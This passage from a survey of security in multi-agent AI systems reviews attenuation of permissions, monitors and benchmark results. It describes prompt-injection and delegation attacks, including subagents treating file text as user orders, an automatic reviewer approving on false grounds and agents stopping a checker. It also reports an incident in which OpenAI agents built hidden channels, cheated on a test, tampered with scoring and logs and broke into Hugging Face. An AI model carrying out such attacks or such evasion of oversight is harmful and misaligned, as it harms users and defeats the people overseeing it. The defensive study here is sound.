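The induction is about permissions, and an agent's effects on the world stay within its permissions only if the monitor knows what each action will do. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make this explicit. They write Req(a) for the effects that action a requests, as the monitor has verified them, and Eff(S, a) for the effects it really has when the system is in state S. The user fixes a ceiling B. The agent's active authority at a given moment, P, lies within B, and the monitor admits an action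 only if the requested effects lie within P. This gives

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The monitor can enforce the second and third inclusions by comparing sets. The first is an assumption about how accurately the monitor represents the system, and Zhang and Zhang show how it can fail. A coding agent has permission to run local tests. Someone adds a network service to its setup, and the surrounding software reloads the configuration without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to the new service. The monitor receives a request to run local tests and applies its rules correctly, but data leaves the machine, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

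The fuller theorem requires a child's authority to lie within the overlap of its parent's authority and what its subtask needs. It also requires delegation depth to be finite but sets no specific maximum. The conclusion is that every protected effect falls within at least one ceiling that the user issued.

The words "at least one" matter in the invoice case because, if the user authorised payments for a different job this morning and that grant is still active, an unwanted payment falls within one of the user's ceilings. Zhang and Zhang require the monitor to justify each action by a single grant, which prevents an agent from combining two. But the monitor must also stop the summary task from using this morning's grant, which requires judging whether the action serves that grant's goal. The theorem does not cover that judgement.

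An agent's authority can change during a task while its ceiling stays fixed. A coding agent needs more authority when it moves from testing to publishing, even if none of its software changes. Under Zhang and Zhang's scheme, its active authority can rise given suitable evidence, such as a record of passing tests, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. They point out that an agent may be able to produce this evidence itself, in which case the ceiling is the only security guarantee. The paper is entirely formal and reports no measurements.

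### Older results on leaking rights

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a more general version of this problem. It models a system as a table with a row for each party, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it.

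They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. To do so, they built a Turing machine, an idealised computer, inside the table. Cells hold the symbols on the machine's tape, and each command carries out one of its steps. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety would also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

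The result covers the whole class of systems, but the question is decidable for some restricted ones, such as those where each command performs only one basic operation. Attenuation is a restriction that makes it easy to answer a different question, which is whether any agent in a chain can get a right outside S₀. None can, though the designer may still be unable to predict which agent will end up with a given right.

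The safety question is much simpler under fixed rules like those of the take-grant model. A party with a "take" right over another can take any right the other holds. A party with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Parties can also create new parties and give up rights. Lipton and Snyder's *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977) covers graphs in which every point is an active party. In such a graph, one party can acquire a right exactly when a path of take and grant arrows connects it to a party that already has that right. Software can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

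Access can pass between two parties in either direction, whichever way the arrow between them points. Suppose A can read a file and has a take right over B, while B has no rights over A. B can still get access to the file with A's help. First, B creates a new party N, over which it has both take and grant rights. A takes from B the right to grant to N and uses it to give N access to the file. B then takes that access from N.

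This works only if A cooperates. A company might trust its employees not to cooperate, but agents can follow instructions they find in an email, so a cautious designer should assume that any agent might. A right can cross ten connections as surely as one, whether or not the graph has a cycle.

### What *Bounded Agents* tested

*Bounded Agents* combines attenuation with several other checks, and its best-known results come from one of those other checks. A single independent researcher designed the system and ran the tests. The code and data are public, but nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments.

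Besides its scope, each session has a budget with six ceilings:

- delegation depth
- cumulative "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agents could do
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the mixing of different domains
- computing cost

The ceilings can only fall along a chain, and whatever a delegate's ancestors have already spent counts against its own ceiling. The paper proves by induction that a delegate can reach only resources that its delegator can reach. The proof covers a single chain, so it does not by itself rule out two delegates of the same agent each spending the same remaining budget.

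Attenuation between agents was tested only in 99 scripted scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops. The monitor correctly allowed the action in 23 of them and correctly refused it in the other 76. The scenarios covered 20 kinds of attack, including attempts to widen a scope and to exceed the depth ceiling. The results show that the program follows its rules at those depths. The scenarios did not compare different depth limits, and a correct implementation should score 99 out of 99 whatever the limit is.

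#### Forbidden combinations of actions

Attenuation cannot stop an agent from combining two permissions it legitimately has, such as reading confidential files and sending email. *Bounded Agents* therefore lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. The monitor records the action types used so far by all agents in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. This also covers the assistant that reads files for one caller and sends email for another, which separate permission checks would miss.

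If every disaster on a list requires a particular pair of action types, and the ban includes at least one such pair for each disaster, then no permitted sequence of actions can produce any of them, because the monitor would block the second action of the pair once the first had occurred. This proof assumes that the monitor checks actions one at a time.

The main test used InjecAgent, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents with tools. It has 544 attempts to steal data and 510 attempts to do direct harm. The test ran no language model. It took the attacker's tool call as given and recorded whether the monitor let it through.

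| Combinations forbidden | Data stealing succeeded | Direct harm succeeded | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full list | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |
| Full list minus one pair | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |

These numbers measure only the ban on combinations, because InjecAgent's cases involve a single agent and there was no delegated authority for attenuation to narrow. The drop from 100% to 0% depends on a complete list of banned combinations, and leaving out one pair let about 217 thefts through. The remaining direct harm came from single actions that the agent had permission to take. The invoice payment would be one of these whenever the finance agent is allowed to pay.

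On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the monitor again depended on careful labelling. It blocked all 200 disruptive attacks and 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two kinds of export tool that the test had classified as only writing data. When one pair was missing from the list, all 200 disruptive attacks succeeded.

The ban could also stop the invoice attack if it prohibited paying after reading outside email, but a user who wants an emailed invoice paid needs that combination. *Bounded Agents* lets a session's declared purpose lift the ban on a pair, and the ban then no longer protects against a fraudulent payment. Longer forbidden sequences, which catch a thief who first copies a secret into an internal file, have no such exception. None of these bans extends across sessions, so an attacker can read in one session and send in the next.

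#### Attacks by a fully compromised model, and lost tasks

*Bounded Agents* also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a live model does office, banking, travel and chat tasks while an attacker tries to interfere. So that the results wouldn't depend on the model's own resistance, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, in 609 pairings of task and attack. The success rate of attempts to send data or money out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero, mainly because of the ban on combinations. Success fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, mainly because each action was checked against the declared purpose.

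Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, so the monitor could not distinguish them from it. The other four exploited a pair of actions missing from the list, reading followed by deleting.

The protection made the agent finish fewer tasks. The next table shows the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed across 949 combinations of task and attack, averaged over three runs.

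| Kind of work | No protection | Strict | With simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Chat | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The strict setting blocked every action that needed human approval, and overall completion fell by 13.9 percentage points. In the other setting, the test approved these actions automatically, and completion fell by 8.6 points. The second figure assumes an approver who is always available and always agrees, so completion might well fall further in real use. Neither figure measures the effect of attenuation alone.

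One comparison suggests that these benchmarks are a poor test of attenuation. Progent, another system that restricts tool calls, controls what a single agent may do but has no rule for narrowing authority between agents. In a matched test on AgentDojo, it also reduced attack success to zero, and it completed slightly more tasks, by a weighted difference of 1.6 percentage points.

*Bounded Agents* includes 23 attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. The monitor blocked 23 of 24 attack variants and, as expected, missed the one that split the attack between two sessions. The same person designed the attacks and the defence, so these results are weaker evidence than an outsider's attempt to break the defence would be.

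### What *DelegateGuard* tested

*DelegateGuard* comes closer to testing delegation itself. Each grant specifies a holder, a purpose, labels for the data the holder may carry, permitted operations, permitted destinations (sinks) and a remaining delegation depth. A child grant's purpose must lie within its parent's. Its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's, and its remaining depth must be lower. Revoking a grant also disables every grant below it.

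The basic test has 45 attacks, combining five office workflows, three ways of delivering the hostile text and three goals. The goals are to send data to an outside address, create a child with more authority than its parent, and act after the user has cancelled the task. The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. *DelegateGuard* calls the test a conformance check because every attack breaks a written rule and any correct program would block it.

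Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively, and the monitor blocked all of these proposals. In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and could try again after the monitor refused a proposal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it, and every legitimate task still finished.

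All 9 leaks came from the code review workflow, where an agent legitimately posts comments that outsiders can read. A compromised agent can put a secret in one of these comments. *DelegateGuard* proves that no monitor of its kind could prevent this, because a monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret. If it allows the first, it also allows the second. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that ignores the account number on a payment.

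A simple list of allowed destinations sometimes did as well as *DelegateGuard*. Each let through 3 of 26 attacks by an adversary who mostly stayed within granted authority, compared with 18 without any protection. In ten further cases, *DelegateGuard* blocked every action and the list allowed every one. Five of these actions were by agents whose task the user had cancelled, and five sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. A filter that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak among the 26 attacks but also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

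#### Changing the first grant

The most informative experiment kept the monitor fixed and varied S₀, the grant at the top of the chain. With a minimal grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. Adding one outside address "for convenience" allowed 30 to succeed. These were presumably the 15 attempts to send data out and the 15 attempts to give a child extra authority, because only the attacks after cancellation still failed. Once the parent had the outside address, giving it to a child was no longer amplification. Attenuation therefore does not correct a mistake in S₀.

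The same experiment comes closest to testing depth on its own. When the first grant allowed extra delegation depth, no additional attacks succeeded and the monitor blocked no legitimate actions. One overly permissive destination did far more damage than extra depth. This is only weak evidence that depth is harmless, because none of the attacks seems to have needed a long chain, and extra depth has no effect if it goes unused. The experiment also did not test a depth limit that was too low for the work.

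### How far deployed frameworks enforce it

Popular agent frameworks probably do not narrow authority at each hop by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that none of the four did so. The three frameworks also made no authorisation decisions outside the model. MCP did better on other points, such as restricting each access token to a particular server.

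The evidence varies in strength. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of MCP. They tested only particular versions with default settings, and they note that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses this gap. Still, the finding fits the documentation of other agent products. In Claude Code, a subagent can have a tool server that its parent lacks, and OpenClaw's subagents can fall back on shared login credentials.

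Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 random delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on a single broad credential, a compromised subagent could take all 8,100 actions. With attenuated credentials, it could take only the actions in its assigned subtask, 1.5 on average. They acknowledge that the size of this gap reflects the system they invented. But a larger system gives a subagent with the broad credential more actions to misuse, while one with an attenuated credential stays confined to its task.

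Their version also ties each credential to the agent that received it, so an attacker who steals one must impersonate that agent to use it. As they had expected, the protection failed in the one test where the attacker could impersonate the agent.

Developers can use two existing kinds of access token, Macaroons and Biscuit, which let a holder add restrictions before passing a token on. Nobody further down the chain can remove those restrictions. Checking authorisation also adds little delay. A check took 1 to 2 microseconds in *DelegateGuard* and about 2.6 microseconds in Dantuluri and Sundi's program, far less time than a single call to a language model. It is harder to route every protected action through the check and to write a first grant that fits the task.

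## Attacks that succeed inside a permitted graph

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models agent frameworks as trees, which have no cycles, and still identifies four faults that let one compromised agent harm the others.

### Four faults in a tree

They mainly attacked OpenClaw, in its default configuration except that they turned on command-line access. By default, subagents in that version had every tool except those for listing, reading, messaging and starting sessions. All four attacks involved only a main agent and the subagents directly below it, so a depth limit of 1 would have permitted them all.

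Cai and colleagues also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, whose subagents do one task and hold no continuing conversation.

| Fault | Demonstration in OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited memory | A subagent whose job was to tell jokes obeyed a rule meant only for the main agent | Limited, because subagents start from a prompt written for their role |
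| Missing access control | A subagent ran a disguised program and set it to start again at login | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Stale state | The main agent's record still called a file safe after a subagent had changed the file | Present |
| Termination of siblings | One subagent stopped another that was still working | Not applicable |

In the first fault, each child agent starts with a copy of its parent's memory, so hostile text in the first agent's memory reaches every descendant. A depth limit reduces the number of generations that receive the text, but the first generation still has it. Attenuation doesn't help either, because it compares agents' permissions, not the contents of their memory.

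Attenuation would also have allowed the disguised program to run, because the main agent had command-line access too. Only limiting the subagent's permissions to what its task required would have stopped it.

Stale records are a problem for guardians because an approval that was correct when given may be wrong a minute later, after another agent has edited the file. Similarly, a subagent that has already started may carry on with an instruction after the user withdraws it. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of changes, which software would check before accepting any result based on an older version.

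An agent that can terminate its siblings could remove a guardian altogether. The demonstration involved two subagents that reported Bitcoin prices, but a compromised agent could try the same on a checker, and barring the checker from delegating would not protect it. Cai and colleagues would let an agent stop another only if it is that agent's parent, with an exception for the main agent. Permission checks could use the tree as a record of which agent is the parent. It is somewhat unclear where the check belongs, because they attribute the termination to the agent's reasoning and not to a particular tool call, although some software must have stopped the sibling.

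They repeated the OpenClaw attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five were susceptible. This supports their view that the faults lie in the framework. They give no success rates, however, so the tests show that the attacks can work but not how reliably. Hermes and Agent Zero did better, mainly because they have fewer features. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands, which helps only if the user recognises the danger.

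### When a file's text becomes a user's request

A single delegation can make a model more likely to follow hostile text. Developers train language models to give more weight to instructions from the system and the user than to text returned by a tool. But when an agent delegates a task, the harness (the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools) usually presents the task to the subagent as a user message. If the agent has included hostile text from a tool in the task, the subagent may give that text the weight of a user instruction. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction privilege escalation.

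They rank the levels as tool < user < system. Let P(c) be the level at which a piece of text c first reaches an agent, and P′(c) the level at which the harness later presents it. Escalation occurs when P′(c) > P(c). When an agent reads text in a file and then puts it into a subagent's task, P(c) is "tool" and P′(c) is "user".

In Codex, GPT-5.5 read a request in a project's files to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It inspected the server, identified it as dangerous and refused to start it. When the main agent instead passed the request to a subagent running the same model, the subagent started the server. The researchers then turned on Codex's automatic reviewer, which rated the action as high risk but approved it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

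The main experiment covered six coding agents and 13 harmful objectives, among them leaking credentials, deleting a database and giving an attacker remote access. The harmful code was always in plain view. For comparison, He and colleagues tried three existing kinds of attack in which the hostile text stayed at the tool level. They allowed up to ten attempts at each objective. These are the results without automatic review:

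| Agent and model | Objectives reached by the best existing attack | Objectives reached through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 13 | 72.5% |

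Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic review. When it was on, the existing attacks achieved no objectives, but the delegation attacks still achieved all 13 in each product.

A score of 13 means only that each objective succeeded at least once in ten tries, so the last column matters too. The two kinds of attack also differed in wording and layout, so the table does not isolate the effect of the message's label as well as the Codex comparison does. Once the text had reached the user level, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. In Claude Code without review, every failed attempt failed before that point. The attacks failed mostly because the main agent did not delegate, and the subagent rarely stopped them.

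The attack needs only one delegation and no cycle. Forbidding delegation entirely would block this version, but text can gain authority in the same way within a single agent. Many coding agents can store a goal or schedule a task, and the harness later presents the stored text as a user message. He and colleagues tested four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and attacks through each route achieved all 13 objectives. In two of the four, the reviewer would not have seen the stored text as a user message, so they ran those tests without the reviewer.

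A rule against delegation by terminal guardians would not have helped the reviewers either, because they reached their verdicts themselves. They were working from a transcript that attributed the request to the wrong author.

An attacker can also change what a role does without changing the role graph. In another test, He and colleagues used delegation to install a custom subagent under the name of a built-in one. The graph kept the same names and arrows, but one name now referred to an agent with the attacker's standing instructions. Installation succeeded in 46.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the product. When the instructions contained the harmful code itself, the attack achieved none of the 13 objectives in Claude Code and all of them in OpenCode. When they referred to a separate script, it achieved all 13 in all six products. Software that enforces a role graph therefore has to verify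 each agent's definition as well as its name.

The obvious repair is to record where text first came from and show that record to both the subagent and the reviewer. This is easy if the main agent copies a sentence from a file. If the agent reads the file and then writes the task in its own words, the software can't easily tell which parts came from the user. The software could treat everything the agent writes after reading a file as untrusted, but a coding agent reads files almost immediately, so nearly all of its delegated tasks would be untrusted.

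### A search agent that opens the front door

AIOS-AutoGen, a multi-agent framework, broadcasts each agent's messages to all the others. In a demonstration from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a user installs a search agent from an outside developer. The agent contains hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before it searches. It has no access to the lock, but a smart-lock agent receives its message and opens the door.

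This is a confused deputy attack along a single arrow between the two agents. The search agent need not be malicious, because hostile text on a web page can lead an honest one to send the same message. The researchers also demonstrated similar attacks on standard AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages to particular recipients.

None of the three limits forbids the message, but a list of permitted arrows could, by leaving out the arrow from the search agent to the lock, which few households need. ControlValve, a defence proposed by Jha and colleagues (2025), works this way. It enforces a permitted control-flow graph, which specifies which agents may act after which others, along with contextual rules for individual steps. ControlValve needs a trusted central controller, as *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) points out,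 so it does not suit systems in which nobody oversees all the agents.

A permitted graph would be enough to protect the door. But like the certificate patterns of Bandmann and colleagues, it would allow the invoice payment, so contextual rules presumably have to stop that.

An attack can succeed even when the exact order of operations is fixed. *CaMeL*, a defence for single agents, plans its tool calls from the user's request before it reads any outside text. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation* describes a test in which a homeowner asked such a system to give his daughter access to the door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had changed the ID in the message, so the system followed its plan but gave access to the wrong person.

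#### Following the information

The same paper proposes a defence called SEAgent, which tracks where information goes. During each run, it builds a graph with arrows for messages between agents, calls to tools and their results. The graph may contain cycles. Each tool carries labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is, and how trustworthy and private its results are.

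One policy blocks any path from a tool that returns unchecked outside content to a tool that writes or executes something moderately or highly sensitive. The block applies however many agents the path passes through, so adding intermediaries doesn't help an attacker. Other policies can prompt the user or allow the action.

SEAgent blocked every attack in its evaluation, which included confused deputy attacks and used the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks. It completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In tests with several agents and several rounds of conversation, it raised the rate of completed goals by up to 10.7%.

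The researchers wrote the policies for the kinds of attack they then tested. A language model helped label the tools, and people checked its work. An action that matches no policy goes ahead, so the 0% result shows that the policies covered the paths these attacks took. It doesn't measure how many harmful paths a company would forget to list.

In the invoice case, the policy would block the payment if the labels marked the inbox as unchecked outside content and the payment as sensitive. It could do this without information about what the user had asked for, so it would also block payment of a real invoice that arrived by email, unless the company replaced the block with a question to the user.

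### The right operation with the wrong account number

When a user wants an invoice paid, a fraudulent payment may be wrong only in its account number. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether common agent software checks such values. It audited particular versions of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three control which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised before running it.

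A format check can confirm that an account number has the right type, but not who owns the account. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, a fixed model output contained a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal process carried out the change. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's proposed check, blocked the identical call because the account was not on the merchant's approved list.

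ScopeGate uses no language model. It refuses a call if the tool is unlisted, a restricted value is not on its list, or an amount exceeds the ceiling. If an action must not happen twice, it also requires a key that identifies the request. The system's operators must write the lists, and no model may add to them, because an attacker who misled the model could otherwise add an account.

None of 48 prepared attempts to get round the check succeeded in the final version. An earlier version allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. In another test, an attacking model saw the reasons for each refusal and tried again for 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Reasons for refusal help an attacker much less against a fixed list than against a guardian. In a separate test, all ten legitimate calls went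 through.

These tests did not vary the shape of the delegation graph, but the fault exists even with one agent and one tool. Delegation may make it worse if a designer gives subagents cheaper models. In a companion test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models, though individual models varied widely.

A list of approved accounts would stop the invoice payment to the new account. It would not stop a payment the user had not ordered if the money went to a real supplier, and someone would have to update the list whenever a supplier changed banks.

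### A compromised checker in a fixed pipeline

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that in effect satisfies all three limits. The Supervisor, which is ordinary software, passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor, always in that order. The Validator cannot delegate its job to another agent. The Researcher and Validator both use a Gemma 4 model.

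The test had 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones, each run three times per condition. One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The other put a false claim of prior approval into a document that the Researcher retrieved. A separate authorisation layer could check each action before the Executor ran it.

| Attack | Authorisation layer | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
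|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |

The 100% result follows from the test's design, because the replacement Validator always approved and no later step could overrule it. It still shows that the fixed order added little protection once the Validator had failed.

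The false approval made the Validator more likely to reject tasks, the opposite of what an attacker would want. It rejected every unsafe task and about half of the safe ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, approval labels made some models more compliant. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably due to chance, because the authorisation layer acts only after the Validator has approved a task.

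The authorisation layer had two parts, a signature on each approval and a separate list of permitted actions. Safin and colleagues tested each part alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The list stopped every unsafe task and the signature stopped none. They ran this comparison only once, but the signature's failure is easy to explain, because a signature proves only that someone with the key approved an action, and the attacker had the key.

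The first version of the list came from the test's own answer key, so its perfect score meant little. The researchers then wrote a second version as a general list of actions and the resources those actions could use, and it also stopped every unsafe action. But they also wrote the tasks, and real requests may not divide so cleanly.

Safin and colleagues also added a model call that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator saw them. This reduced the rate of wrongly blocked tasks from 49.1% to 7.4%. With this change, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the authorisation layer blocked them.

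### Where cycles and length do matter

Laws and colleagues studied AgentNet, a system with no orchestrator, where limits on the graph would have more effect. Each agent does part of a task and sends the rest to another agent it chooses, until one of them answers the user. An agent can receive the same task more than once.

In the tests, four agents each held some of the information needed for a task, and one agent was malicious. Each of the 20 tasks was run five times. With GPT-6.1 Sol and no attacker, a task took about three hops. The next table gives the results for that model with the malicious agent. The hop counts are averages calculated from the reported multiples of the normal number.

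| What the malicious agent did | Result | Hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a false answer | 100% of otherwise correct tasks failed | 2 |
| Rewrote the task | 100% failed | 3 |
| Falsified an intermediate result | 46% failed | 4 |
| Padded the task with useless text | 7.7 times the input tokens | 4 |
| Always chose the least capable agent | 3.7 times the input tokens | 19 |
| Had the work sent back repeatedly | 3.5 times the input tokens | 36 |
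| Declared itself the coordinator | 5.8 times the input tokens | 36 |
| Asked one agent for its stored memories | 94% of the relevant memories leaked | 4 |
| Asked every agent for its memories | 93% leaked | 6 |

A limit of ten hops would cut short the three attacks that made the chain very long, but would not affect the typical run of any other attack. The task might still fail, because the agent at the limit would have to answer with whatever information had reached it.

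A ban on sending a task back to an earlier agent would do more in this system. With four agents, it would limit a task to four turns. It would also obstruct memory theft, the one attack in the table that clearly counts as privilege escalation, because an agent can hand over memories only by passing the task back to the thief. This protection depends on AgentNet's unusual design, however. If subagents returned results to their callers, a malicious orchestrator could ask for the memories and receive them as an ordinary result, with no cycle in the delegation graph.

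The ban would also interfere with normal work, since honest agents in this kind of system often handle several steps of one task. Laws and colleagues tested neither limit, so nobody has measured how much the ban would reduce accuracy.

They proposed a signed record of every step instead. Receiving agents can use it to detect some attacks during the run, and an auditor using a language model looks for the rest afterwards. Across 13 attacks, the record and the auditor together identified the malicious agent 98% of the time, although for four of the attacks they could only narrow the blame to two agents. The auditor was instructed to assume that an attack had occurred, so the test doesn't show how often it would accuse an honest agent after a normal run. An audit after the run also cannot recover stolen memories.

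### Influence outside the delegation graph

In the AgentNet software, an agent choosing where to send work could read its neighbours' memories. No check on delegation would have detected this channel, which did not match the system's published description. Laws and colleagues disabled it before their tests and saw no measurable change in accuracy.

Shared storage has the same effect on a larger scale. A tree of n agents has n − 1 delegation arrows. If all the agents can read and write one folder, each can influence every other, which gives n(n − 1) routes. For 100 agents, that is 99 arrows and 9,900 routes. However deep the tree is, any two agents are two steps apart, since one can write a file and the other can read it.

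Monitoring the flow of information helps only if the monitor connects the call that writes a file to the later call that reads it. SEAgent adds a new point to its graph for each tool call, so its description provides no arrow between the two. It could still catch the next action of the agent that reads the file if the label on the reading tool marked its results as untrusted. If the label marked shared files as trustworthy, hostile text could pass between agents unnoticed.

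#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models in sandboxes that should have kept the agents apart. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and used it for days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

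Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked together to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models used unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. They reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

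The intended design had no arrows between these 1,200 agents. Such a graph has no cycles and a depth of 0, so no limit on delegation could make it stricter. The agents coordinated anyway because their sandboxes were less separate than the design assumed.

The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products would fail this way. The models were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the main one was a highly capable model for internal research. OpenAI also commissioned the outside investigation and limited the dates it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The incident does show that a large group of agents can build its own channel when the infrastructure leaves an opening.

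Most of the repairs OpenAI plans are to that infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists tighter network and access controls, stronger confinement of running code, regular security tests and more monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also plans to change how it trains and evaluates models. It claims that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but they were not in place for this test.

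## What the limits cost in completed work

Experiments so far suggest that agents complete almost as much work with a moderate depth limit as without one. Wrong refusals, and correct refusals that come halfway through a task, may well reduce completed work more.

### How deep agents go without a limit

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, an agent that turns a question into a short program. Each step can be ordinary code, a single call to a language model, or a new copy of DOLORES with a smaller question. The researchers ran it with three models on four sets of difficult questions and recorded the greatest depth in each of 14,148 runs. The average was 2.9, and only 12 runs went deeper than 10, all of which finished.

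The paper recommends a depth limit of about 10 for production use, which would have affected fewer than one run in a thousand. A limit of 3 could have cut short many more, because it is close to the average depth. Depth varied somewhat with the model. Eight of the 12 deepest runs came from the smallest model, while a larger model from the same family never went beyond 7.

These figures help to estimate how much ordinary work a limit would prevent, but they can't establish which limit is right under attack, because the questions were benign. An attacker who wants to run up a bill can write input that keeps agents delegating, so very deep runs could be much more common than 12 in 14,148. A fraudulent payment, as in the invoice case, may need only one delegation.

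### What delegation adds

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer gains from delegation. Its orchestrator writes a script that starts many subagents in parallel, each with its own context, file tools and ability to run code. Subagents can start more subagents, with a default depth limit of 3.

The test used 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark that requires combining information from all over a long document. One document had 1,772 labelled entries, and the longest ran to about 4 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). All four methods in this table used GPT-5:

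| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole document given to the model | 59.22% |
| Recursive model calls without file tools | 64.38% |
| Codex as a single agent | 71.75% |
| Recursive agents with a full set of tools | 81.36% |

The gain over Codex was 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 to 14.8. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the Codex score, which came from an earlier paper. The new method scored below Codex's overall average in four of the 13 document-length groups, including the one with the longest documents. Each group had only about 15 questions, so this may be due to chance.

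Lumer and colleagues did not vary the depth, so their comparison doesn't show how much the depth limit matters. The whole gain could have come from the first level of subagents. Subagents also had the same kinds of tools as their parent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would remain if each subagent had only the authority it needed for its part of the task.

DOLORES also beat the best competing method in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To test whether the extra computing explained the gain, the researchers had the strongest competitor answer repeatedly and take a majority vote, using about as many tokens as DOLORES. The competitor's scores changed by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES stayed ahead. DOLORES also needed human-written examples of how to break up each kind of task. Without them, its scores fell by 70% on average.

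Coding results are more mixed. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without. Turning subagents off amounts to a depth limit of 0, so the experiment measures how the strictest possible limit affects task completion. The table shows the share of tasks completed with subagents, then without them.

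| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one issue in existing code (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.0% / 71.0% | 59.0% / 83.0% | 59.0% / 77.0% |
| Translating code to another language (RepoZero) | 40.7% / 40.0% | 26.7% / 42.7% | 38.7% / 37.3% |
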